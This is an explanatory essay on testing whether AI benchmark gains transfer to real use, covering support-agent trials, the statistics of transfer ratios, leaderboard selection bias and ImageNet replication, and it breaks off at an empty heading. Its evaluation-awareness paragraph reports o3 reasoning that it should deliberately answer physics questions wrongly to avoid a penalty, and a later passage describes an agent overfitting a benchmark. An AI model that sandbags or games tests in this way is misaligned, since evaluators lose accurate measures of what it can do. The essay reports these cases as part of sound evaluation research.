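# Testing whether benchmark gains carry over to uncontrolled conditions

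## What a benchmark holds fixed, and what it means for a gain to transfer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The practice goes back to the late 1950s and spread in the late 1980s, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In the 2010s, laboratories competed for years over ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories, and that contest drove the rise of deep learning. Later, technology executives quoted shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Such a score matters as evidence about other work, where nobody has set the tasks or the correct answers in advance, and researchers can test how good that evidence is.

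Suppose a company runs an AI agent for customer support, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds as well as talk. The engineers build a new version that scores 70% on a support benchmark, up from 60%. The manager of the support department wants to know whether customers will notice.

### What stays the same while the score is taken

*τ-bench* (2024) is a close real counterpart to the invented benchmark. It places an agent in an imitation airline or online shop, gives it a policy document and tools, and has it deal with a customer. The scored environment is everything that such a benchmark holds fixed while it scores a system. It has five main parts.

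The most visible thing a benchmark holds fixed is its sample of tasks. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, which stand in for every request a customer might make. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks in real workplaces overlap and have goals that change partway through. Some benchmark tasks are also faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, went through the transcripts of 13 models on the airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50. When they dropped those tasks, the average rate at which a model solved the same task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

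A benchmark also fixes the tools and surroundings, including the database, the company's rules and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the amount of computing allowed, and that products in real use often run with different settings. The manager's own order system may be slow or full of outdated records.

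The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. In τ-bench, a program compares the final state of the database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the required information. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer and then asked them how it went. They considered the conversation a success in 70.6% of the cases the program had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of the cases it had passed. This difference matters to a manager who cares about what customers notice, although the customer's judgment can also be wrong, since a role-player may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

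τ-bench also fixes the user, because its customer is itself a language model. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent, the tasks and the grading program and replaced only the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tend to volunteer their details at the start and stay polite when the agent blunders. Even the choice of simulator matters. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tried four models as the customer for one unchanged agent on the retail tasks, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That is nearly the size of the ten-point gain in the invented case, and nobody had touched the agent.

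The last condition a benchmark may hold fixed is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Benchmark designers rarely set out to control it, but an artificial shop with tidy fictional customers may supply the same clues on every run, while live customers do not. Evaluation awareness can raise or lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

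When the manager releases the new version to customers, all five can change at once. The target conditions are the uncontrolled conditions that people will rely on the system in, and that they take the score as evidence about.

### Two different questions

When the manager asks "Can I trust the 70%?", she may be asking how far the agent's success rate with real customers will fall short of 70%. The level gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and its score under target conditions. Or she may be asking whether customers will do better with the new version than with the old. A gain is the improvement from one system, or version of it, to another on the same measure. The transfer ratio is the gain under target conditions divided by the gain on the benchmark. It is 1 if the gain carried over in full and 0 if none of it did.

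Suppose two companies see the same rise on the benchmark and then measure success with live customers.

| | Benchmark, old → new | Live, old → new | Level gap of the new version | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% → 70% | 35% → 45% | 25 points | 1.0 |
| Company B | 60% → 70% | 64% → 65% | 5 points | 0.1 |

Company A's ten-point benchmark improvement carried over fully to customers, even though the new version scored 70% on the benchmark and manages only 45% in live use. This is because real customers are harder for both versions by the same amount. Company B's live result is only five points below its benchmark score, but its customers got almost nothing from the upgrade. This could happen if the benchmark contained a cluster of odd requests that the old version always failed and the new version learned to handle, but that live customers hardly ever make.

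So the gap between a single system's performance on the benchmark and in uncontrolled conditions can't show whether gains transfer. Testing transfer requires measuring at least two versions of the system in both settings, with enough data to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Levels and comparisons behave differently in practice. Hardt reports that in the ImageNet years, image classifiers' accuracy did not replicate from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but their ranking did to a surprising degree. He concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He is less confident about language models, which train on uncontrolled quantities of web text, so a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". A stable ranking is also a weaker result than full transfer, as with Company B, where the ranking held up by one point.

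Psychologists who design tests have long called part of this criterion validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term for whether the differences a benchmark shows between models relate to relevant outcomes outside it. The paper also cautions that correcting a benchmark's bad questions improves the test internally but does not by itself make it more predictive.

### Two support agents that went live

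Companies have run the manager's experiment, with opposite results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank Nubank that answers customers whose new card has not arrived. The team scored each version offline, on prepared conversations with no live customer, and then tested ten versions on live traffic against the existing system. Versions with fewer offline failures earned higher ratings from customers right after the chat. The two versions that improved most offline, cutting the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points, gained 37 points on the bank's customer-rating scale, while a version that had barely improved offline gained almost nothing live.

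This is good evidence that gains can carry over, though in fairly easy circumstances. The original agent could only search help pages and pass customers to a human, while later versions could also track a parcel and send a new card. Even a crude offline test could have detected that improvement. The team also dropped versions that scored poorly offline, so nobody knows how customers would have rated them.

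*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. One was trained partly to match the way human operators phrase and structure replies. An AI judge calibrated against human annotations preferred that version in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. But in a nine-day randomised trial, the preferred version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version.

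In this pair, the version the judge preferred offline did worse live. A different offline measure, the share of answers with unsupported claims or broken rules, ranked the two correctly, at 23.5% for that version and 8.6% for the other. But it did not predict the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had about twice the 8.6% rate of flagged answers yet closed 85.2% of conversations, the most in the same trial. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that closing a conversation is not the same as solving the customer's problem.

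### Why a gain may not carry over

Researchers have names for the usual reasons, and several of them overlap.

Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of input, or how often they occur, between the benchmark and the place of use. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent succeeded in 50.6% of retail tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tests only with the first group but serves both has a distribution shift.

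Overfitting to a test means raising the score through choices that help only on that test's items. If the support team tries forty prompts on the same hundred tasks and keeps the one that scores highest, part of that prompt's lead over the others is due to luck on those tasks.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers. According to *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay from Notes from the Circus, an OpenAI audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its answer from the task's ID number alone.

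Shortcut learning happens when a system learns a feature that correlates with the right answer in the benchmark instead of the concept the benchmark was meant to test. For example, if every benchmark customer who mentions a gift happens to be ineligible for a refund, an agent can learn to refuse at the word "gift" without consulting the policy. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that a high score can indicate broader ability only in the absence of both contamination and shortcuts.

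External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. Kirgis and colleagues contrast it with internal validity, which is the extent to which the score reflects the system's capability. They looked at airline tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, but they differed roughly fourfold in how often the customer talked them into breaking policy. An airline whose passengers learned to push for exceptions would therefore get very different results from the two models.

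Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Gupta and colleagues give an example from their own field. A team can usually raise customers' ratings of its agent by sending the hard cases and the angry customers to human staff, leaving the agent only the easy ones. Unlike overfitting, this way of raising the rating without helping anyone will not show up when the agent is tested on new questions, because it works on those too.

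### Five kinds of test

Researchers can test whether a gain transfers by removing the controls a few at a time. The table lists the tests roughly in order, from the one that keeps the most controls to the one that keeps the fewest.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set: new items that follow the original recipe and postdate the systems | Whether the gain depended on the old items, through overfitting or contamination | Whether the recipe resembles real use |
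| Shifted data: inputs of other kinds, or in other proportions | Whether the gain survives a particular change, such as a new group of customers | Whether it survives changes nobody thought to include |
| Held-out environment: a task world, tool set or domain that developers kept out of training and tuning | Whether the system learned a skill that works outside its training surroundings | Whether it copes with a world that no tester designed |
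| Changed grader: a different judge of success, such as an expert in place of a program | Whether the gain depended on what the first grader overlooked | Whether the tasks resemble real requests |
| Field evidence: measurements from real use, such as trials, usage records or hand-graded work | Whether the gain appeared in one real setting, on the outcome measured there | Often, why it did or did not, and whether it would elsewhere |

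A fresh test set changes the fewest of the conditions a benchmark holds fixed, but people often think it shows more than it does. Executive Gov reports that NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A fresh test set checks generalized accuracy, but only on similar questions, which leave out most of what a customer might do.

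A gain on a second benchmark is also weak evidence of transfer by itself. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found cases where scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks with a common design, such as the same task structure or score format, than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A model that improves on two multiple-choice tests may therefore only have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

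The order in the table is loose, because a tester can change the grader at any stage. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, changes it before live testing. It first scores a candidate in simulation by business outcomes, then evaluates every decision in the same transcripts through a separate inspection, and then gives the candidate a share of live traffic alongside the current version.

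Many teams test directly in the field. Among the deployed agents used as case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% had no benchmark set, and their teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns customers to different versions. But live trials are scarce because each one uses up traffic and takes days to produce a result, as *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) points out. The paper accepts an offline score as a guide to which trials to run only if someone has measured how that score relates to live results.

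Live trials can also rank the worse of two models higher. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails, each serving 100 users. Every user starts with a routine request. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a merely usable draft return with another routine one, and those who get a useless draft leave. Both models produce an at least usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker model 30%. But the better model's routine drafts are excellent far more often, so it gets 80 difficult requests in the second round, while the weaker model gets only 10. Averaged over the two rounds, the better model's success rate is 81.1% and the weaker model's is 86.65%.

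People gave the better model harder requests because it was better, and this made its overall rate look worse. The model itself caused this distribution shift, and the randomisation and counting were both sound. Li's remedy is to report which requests each model received, and how it did on each kind, next to the overall rate. The support manager would need the same breakdown, since customers who find that the new agent can handle billing disputes may start bringing them to it.

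## How to calculate whether a gain has transferred

Suppose the engineers from the customer-support example run both versions of their agent on 500 benchmark tasks and 200 tasks from the live service. The success rate rises from 60% to 70% on the benchmark and from 40% to 44% on the live tasks. The transfer ratio is the live gain divided by the benchmark gain, which here is 4/10, or 0.4. But 200 live tasks are too few to support almost any conclusion, including that customers got two fifths of the improvement.

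### How uncertain the ratio is

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of a gain between two separately measured versions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

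| | Old → new | Tasks per version | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60% → 70% | 500 | 10 points | 3.0 points | 4 to 16 |
| Live service | 40% → 44% | 200 | 4 points | 4.9 points | −6 to 14 |

The benchmark gain is uncertain by about 6 points each way, but it is clearly above zero. The live gain is uncertain by about 10 points each way, so the engineers can't tell it from zero or from 10 points, which would be full transfer. Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around the ratio of two uncertain numbers, gives a transfer ratio between −0.6 and 1.9. The ratio also becomes useless when the benchmark gain is close to zero, since it divides by that gain. It is safer to report both gains with their intervals as well as the ratio.

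How many live tasks would have been enough? Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separately measured versions, the number of tasks each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and δ is the gain to detect. With 40%, 44% and a gain of 0.04, this comes to roughly 2,400 tasks per version, twelve times what the engineers had. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many again.

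Pairing, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks needed because comparing results task by task largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Suppose that, out of 200 live tasks, the new version solves 24 that the old one failed and fails 16 that the old one solved. The gain is still 4 points, but its standard error falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the number of tasks needed for 80% power falls from about 2,400 to about 970. Pairing is harder with live customers than on the benchmark, because a customer brings a problem once and only one version can handle it. The team can replay recorded requests to both versions, but then the customer cannot react to what the agent does.

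Repeated runs also help, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

However, repeating tasks is no substitute for adding new ones, and neither is adding closely related tasks. Miller studied a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error tripled when he accounted for the tendency of answers about the same passage to be right or wrong together. A support benchmark that builds twenty tasks around each fictional customer has the same problem. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition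 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Percentage points near 0% and 100%

Even with unlimited data, the transfer ratio can mislead when the live success rate is already high. Suppose a new version raises success from 60% to 70% on the benchmark and from 95% to 96.7% with live customers. The transfer ratio is only 0.17, and it could not have exceeded 0.5 because the live success rate had only five points left to gain. Yet the failure rate fell by a third with live customers, from 5% to 3.3%, and by only a quarter on the benchmark, from 40% to 30%.

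One remedy is to compare odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The upgrade multiplied the odds of success by about 1.55 in both settings, so on this scale the gain carried over in full. The same multiplication would raise a 1% success rate only to about 1.5%. Which scale to use depends on the decision. With 100,000 requests a month, the upgrade from 95% to 96.7% gives the manager 1,700 more successes. If she budgeted for 10,000 more because of the benchmark, she will be 8,300 short, even though the gain in odds carried over.

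### When the mix of tasks differs

A gain can also shrink because live customers request a different mix of tasks than the benchmark contains. Suppose the new version is 10 points better on easy tasks and no better on hard ones. If 80% of benchmark tasks are easy, the benchmark gain will be 8 points. If only 30% of live requests are easy, the live gain will be 3 points. The transfer ratio is then 3/8, or about 0.38, even though the improvement on easy tasks carried over completely.

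The engineers can predict this before launch by reweighting. They measure the gain on each type of task, multiply it by that type's share of live requests, and add up the results. If the live gain is close to the predicted 3 points, the mix of tasks is enough to explain the shortfall. If it is clearly lower, something else is also reducing the gain.

Reweighting is the simplest case of transportability, a theory that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed for medicine and social science. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe. The researcher draws a causal diagram, marks where the two populations may differ, and uses the diagram to work out whether the transfer is possible and what formula to use. In the paper's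 basic example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want the average effect in New York, where the mix of ages is different. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles results by the share of New Yorkers at each age. For the support agent, the upgrade is the treatment and task type replaces age.

Another example from the same work shows why researchers can't reweight by just any variable they have recorded. Suppose they know people's language skills but not their ages, and the two cities have the same age distribution but differ in how language skills relate to age. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. A support team could make the same mistake by treating long messages as hard tasks. If live customers have the same problems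 as the benchmark's customers but describe them at greater length, reweighting by length would wrongly predict a different gain.

The weights are also wrong if the upgrade changes the mix of requests. In the medical version, the treatment alters a biological marker that affects the outcome, so researchers need to know the marker's levels among treated New Yorkers. Similarly, in Li's email example, users gave the better model harder requests. Before launch, a team has no record of the requests its new version will attract.

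Reweighting fails for any type of request that the benchmark lacks, because there is no measured gain to weight. It also fails when tasks with the same label differ in substance, as when an "easy" live refund involves a damaged database record. The reweighted estimate can also be very noisy. In the example, only 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are hard, but they now carry 70% of the weight. At success rates similar to those above, the interval around the predicted 3-point gain is about 9 points each way, compared with 6 for the unweighted gain.

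### The best of many versions

The engineers may have built ten candidates and compared only the highest scorer with the old version. Suppose all ten are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is about what 500 tasks give. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high. (Running all ten on the same tasks reduces this overestimate somewhat, because an easy set of tasks raises every candidate's score.) With a 3-point overestimate, a true gain of 7 points would show up as 10 on the benchmark, and the transfer ratio would be 0.7 even if all 7 points reached customers.

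The best-known dispute about this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 43 counting those on the vision leaderboard.

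Singh and colleagues also submitted models themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They used a simulation to estimate the effect of testing many variants, but the paper gives incompatible figures, reporting a boost of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

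LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated boost depends on how much the variants' scores vary, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. They added that the identical copies' scores had overlapping error ranges, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. They planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if its maker had tested more than ten models in parallel.

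LMArena is right that the 17-point difference between identical copies is ordinary noise, but picking the highest-scoring of several variants turns that noise into an inflated score. The copies' scores were uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, and at that precision the best of 27 equal variants would score roughly 20 points too high. This is about twice LMArena's figure and well below both simulated figures. Like LMArena, the researchers have a stake in the answer, since several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

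Fresh votes remove only the part of a gain that came from luck. If the variants really differ and a company picks the one that Arena visitors like best, its advantage on the Arena will last, but that doesn't show whether anyone else benefits.

### Protecting a test set from reuse

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose the version on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another. But teams usually look at the score, change the system and test again, and each round leaks a little information about the test items. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so that no method could truly do better than 50%. They picked the 500 features that correlated most strongly with the labels in training,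 keeping only those whose correlation also held on the test set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that test set.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developer and the test set. When the developer asks for a score, the program compares performance on the training and test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the program stops answering. Hardt (2015) says in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of test items. He suggests similar protection for the internal benchmarks that companies, like the support team here, use to check improvements before deployment.

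*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for competitions. It shows an entrant a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This blocks a trick that works on ordinary leaderboards, in which an entrant submits many random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Under such an attack, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows by no more than about a quarter.

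Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts such contests. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system because the entrants had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who act only on clear improvements unknowingly follow the Ladder's rule. The protection weakens if one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the amount of test data needed under the Ladder then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

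Software agents make the problem more pressing, since they can repeat the cycle of testing and changing for weeks. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had an agent spend a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns, with instructions not to overfit. The program was then 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on the benchmark the agent had worked with, and ten times slower on one it had not. The reusable holdout and the Ladder might not have caught this, because they keep a score accurate for new items of the same kind, and the second benchmark contained items of a different kind.

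### Correlations across models

A correlation between benchmark scores and performance elsewhere can't show whether a particular gain has transferred, though people often use one to defend a benchmark. Image researchers have found that models' results on two test sets often lie close to a straight line. The slope of that line is not a transfer ratio, because the models differ in many ways at once. Larger models with more training data tend to be better at everything, so almost any two sensible tests will correlate. If a developer changes only one thing, such as adding practice problems in the benchmark's format, the model might gain ten points on the benchmark and none in use. One such model among fifty would hardly affect the correlation.

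Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results correlate at 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this does not show that human voters would prefer the retrained model, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to any claim, based on the 98.6% correlation, that voters would prefer the model.

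To find out whether a training change transfers, a developer has to train otherwise identical models with and without it, then measure each model on the benchmark and under uncontrolled conditions. It is best to repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

### Trusting the ranking instead of the score

Hardt's case for benchmarks rests on rankings, which is a weaker standard than a transfer ratio because it doesn't depend on the size of the gains. The strongest evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), in which Salaudeen and Hardt built an image dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new images. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and the size of each one's improvement over its predecessors was also strongly correlated across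 the two datasets.

This result is about model designs, however, because every model was trained on the new data. The support manager is buying a finished model that hasn't been trained on data from her customers. Some language models may also have been trained specifically for the test, so Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

Close rankings are also fragile. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, includes a re-analysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. More data would settle some of those, but it would not fix another instability, which Hardt describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Many language-model leaderboards combine rankings from different tasks, much as an election combines voters' preferences. As in elections,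 adding a few weak candidates, here models, can change which of the top ones comes first.

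## Image classifiers on new photographs, cameras and hospitals

An image classifier assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tumour". Researchers worked out many of the methods for testing transfer on these systems, partly because the experiments were easy to run. They could download dozens of trained models, collect a few thousand new pictures, and measure how much of a decade's progress on the old test carried over to the new one.

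In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Laboratories had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, testing model after model on the same images, so there was good reason to suspect that some of the progress came from overfitting to those images.

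### Rebuilding the test sets

For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the original. Two graduate students among the authors labelled them, a job that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only photographs from about the same years as the originals. Workers hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, each saw a grid of 48 candidates for a category and clicked on the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who clicked on it is its selection frequency. The team picked 10,000 new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

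Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss with about five years of progress. Yet the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests carried over in full because the better models tended to lose less. A one-point lead on the old test became an average lead of 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet.

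The same is true of individual models. The best model in the study beat AlexNet, an early deep network, by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test and 28.2 on the new one, a transfer ratio of 1.07. The new test is too imprecise to show whether very small gains carry over. Two of the top models were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, where each score is uncertain by about 0.9 points.

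### Why the scores fell

Chance in drawing the new images can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it shifts accuracy by about one percentage point. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old test and harder new images. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, since researchers had chosen them after more rounds of testing, but their scores fell less than those of earlier models. Recht and colleagues concede that their data can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. They suggest that researchers may have avoided overfitting by acting only on clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt had proposed, or because the models were too alike for anyone to pick one that exploited quirks of the test.

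To check the other explanation, they chose two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates.

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every photograph at 0.7 or higher | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

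All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, but the models' average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. A small change in how people filter the images can therefore produce a drop as large as the well-known one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the filtering had gone slightly wrong. They explain the error with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, their records match those of the rigged coins, but they are still fair. Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their photographs, so the Flickr pool probably held more confusing ones, and a Flickr photograph's high selection frequency was more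 likely to be due to luck.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had been slightly ahead in the first measurement. When they reweighted the new photographs to match the originals' remeasured selection frequencies, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and two ways of correcting for this reduced the drop to 4.6 and then to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

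The bias also shows up in the original team's data, so it doesn't depend on differences between the original workers and the new ones, whom Engstrom and colleagues screened more strictly. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the workers per image, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise causes it.

So about two thirds of the drop came from how the new test was built. The remaining 3.6 points could be overfitting or some other difference between the photographs, and the method can't separate the two. The finding about gains still holds, and Engstrom and colleagues accept it. Their warning applies to anyone who builds a new test set by matching items on a noisy rating, including a support team that asks two or three colleagues how hard each new request looks.

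### The line and the distance above it

The team made the rebuilt test sets as close to the originals as they could. Natural shifts are larger differences that arise without anyone editing the pictures, for example when the photographs come from another source or from video. To study these shifts, researchers plot each model as a point, with accuracy on the original test on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test on the vertical axis.

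Researchers usually rescale both axes first, because a percentage point of accuracy means more near 100% than near 50%. They often use the probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the points then fall on a straight line. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, s, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, then

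probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Accuracy on a second test follows the same formula with different values of μ and σ. On this scale, both accuracies are linear functions of skill, so each is a linear function of the other. If the second test is harder on average but equally varied, the slope is exactly 1, so every model's accuracy drops but every gain measured on this scale carries over in full.

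On CIFAR-10, from the weakest to the strongest model in the study's main results, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 98.4% on the old test and from 73.1% to 95.5% on the new one. The gain in percentage points was 1.75 times as large on the new test because accuracy on the old test was already closer to 100%. The two gains are almost equal on the probit scale, which gives more weight to differences near 100%.

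Three ImageNet models show how the line works in practice.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old test, probit | New test, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 |

A line through AlexNet's and PNASNet's scores on the old and new photographs has a slope of 0.94. At ResNet-152's old score, the line predicts 66.7% accuracy on the new photographs. ResNet-152 got 67.0%, which is 0.3 points above the line and well within the margin of error. A model with the same old score that got 70% on the new photographs would be 3.3 points above the line.

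In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call this distance effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on the original test. They fit the line to 78 ordinary models instead of two.

The size of a model's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on the shifted test exceeds what its accuracy on the original test would predict. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first model has the smaller drop but is less accurate on both tests. When a developer moves a model along the line relating the two accuracies, the gain transfers as usual. Raising the model above the line adds accuracy on the shifted test that the original benchmark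 does not measure.

Effective robustness is not enough on its own, because a change can lift a model above the line while making it less accurate everywhere. Networks trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that counts a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames. But comparable networks with that training were 8.5 points less accurate on the test than the same networks without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy a technique produces on the shifted test.

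"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including natural shifts and synthetic ones such as blur and artificial snow. Techniques that protected models against the synthetic changes mostly didn't help with natural ones. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the shifts to new datasets, the notable models with extra data scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points above the accuracy predicted from their ImageNet scores, except for one trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection, which scored 0.2 points below its prediction.

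The shape of the plot also depends on how the shifted test was built. One test contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 all scored near chance on it, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. The transfer ratio would therefore be about zero for an upgrade among the weak models and very high for one among the strong models, more because of the filter than the upgrades.

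### Satellites, camera traps and hospitals

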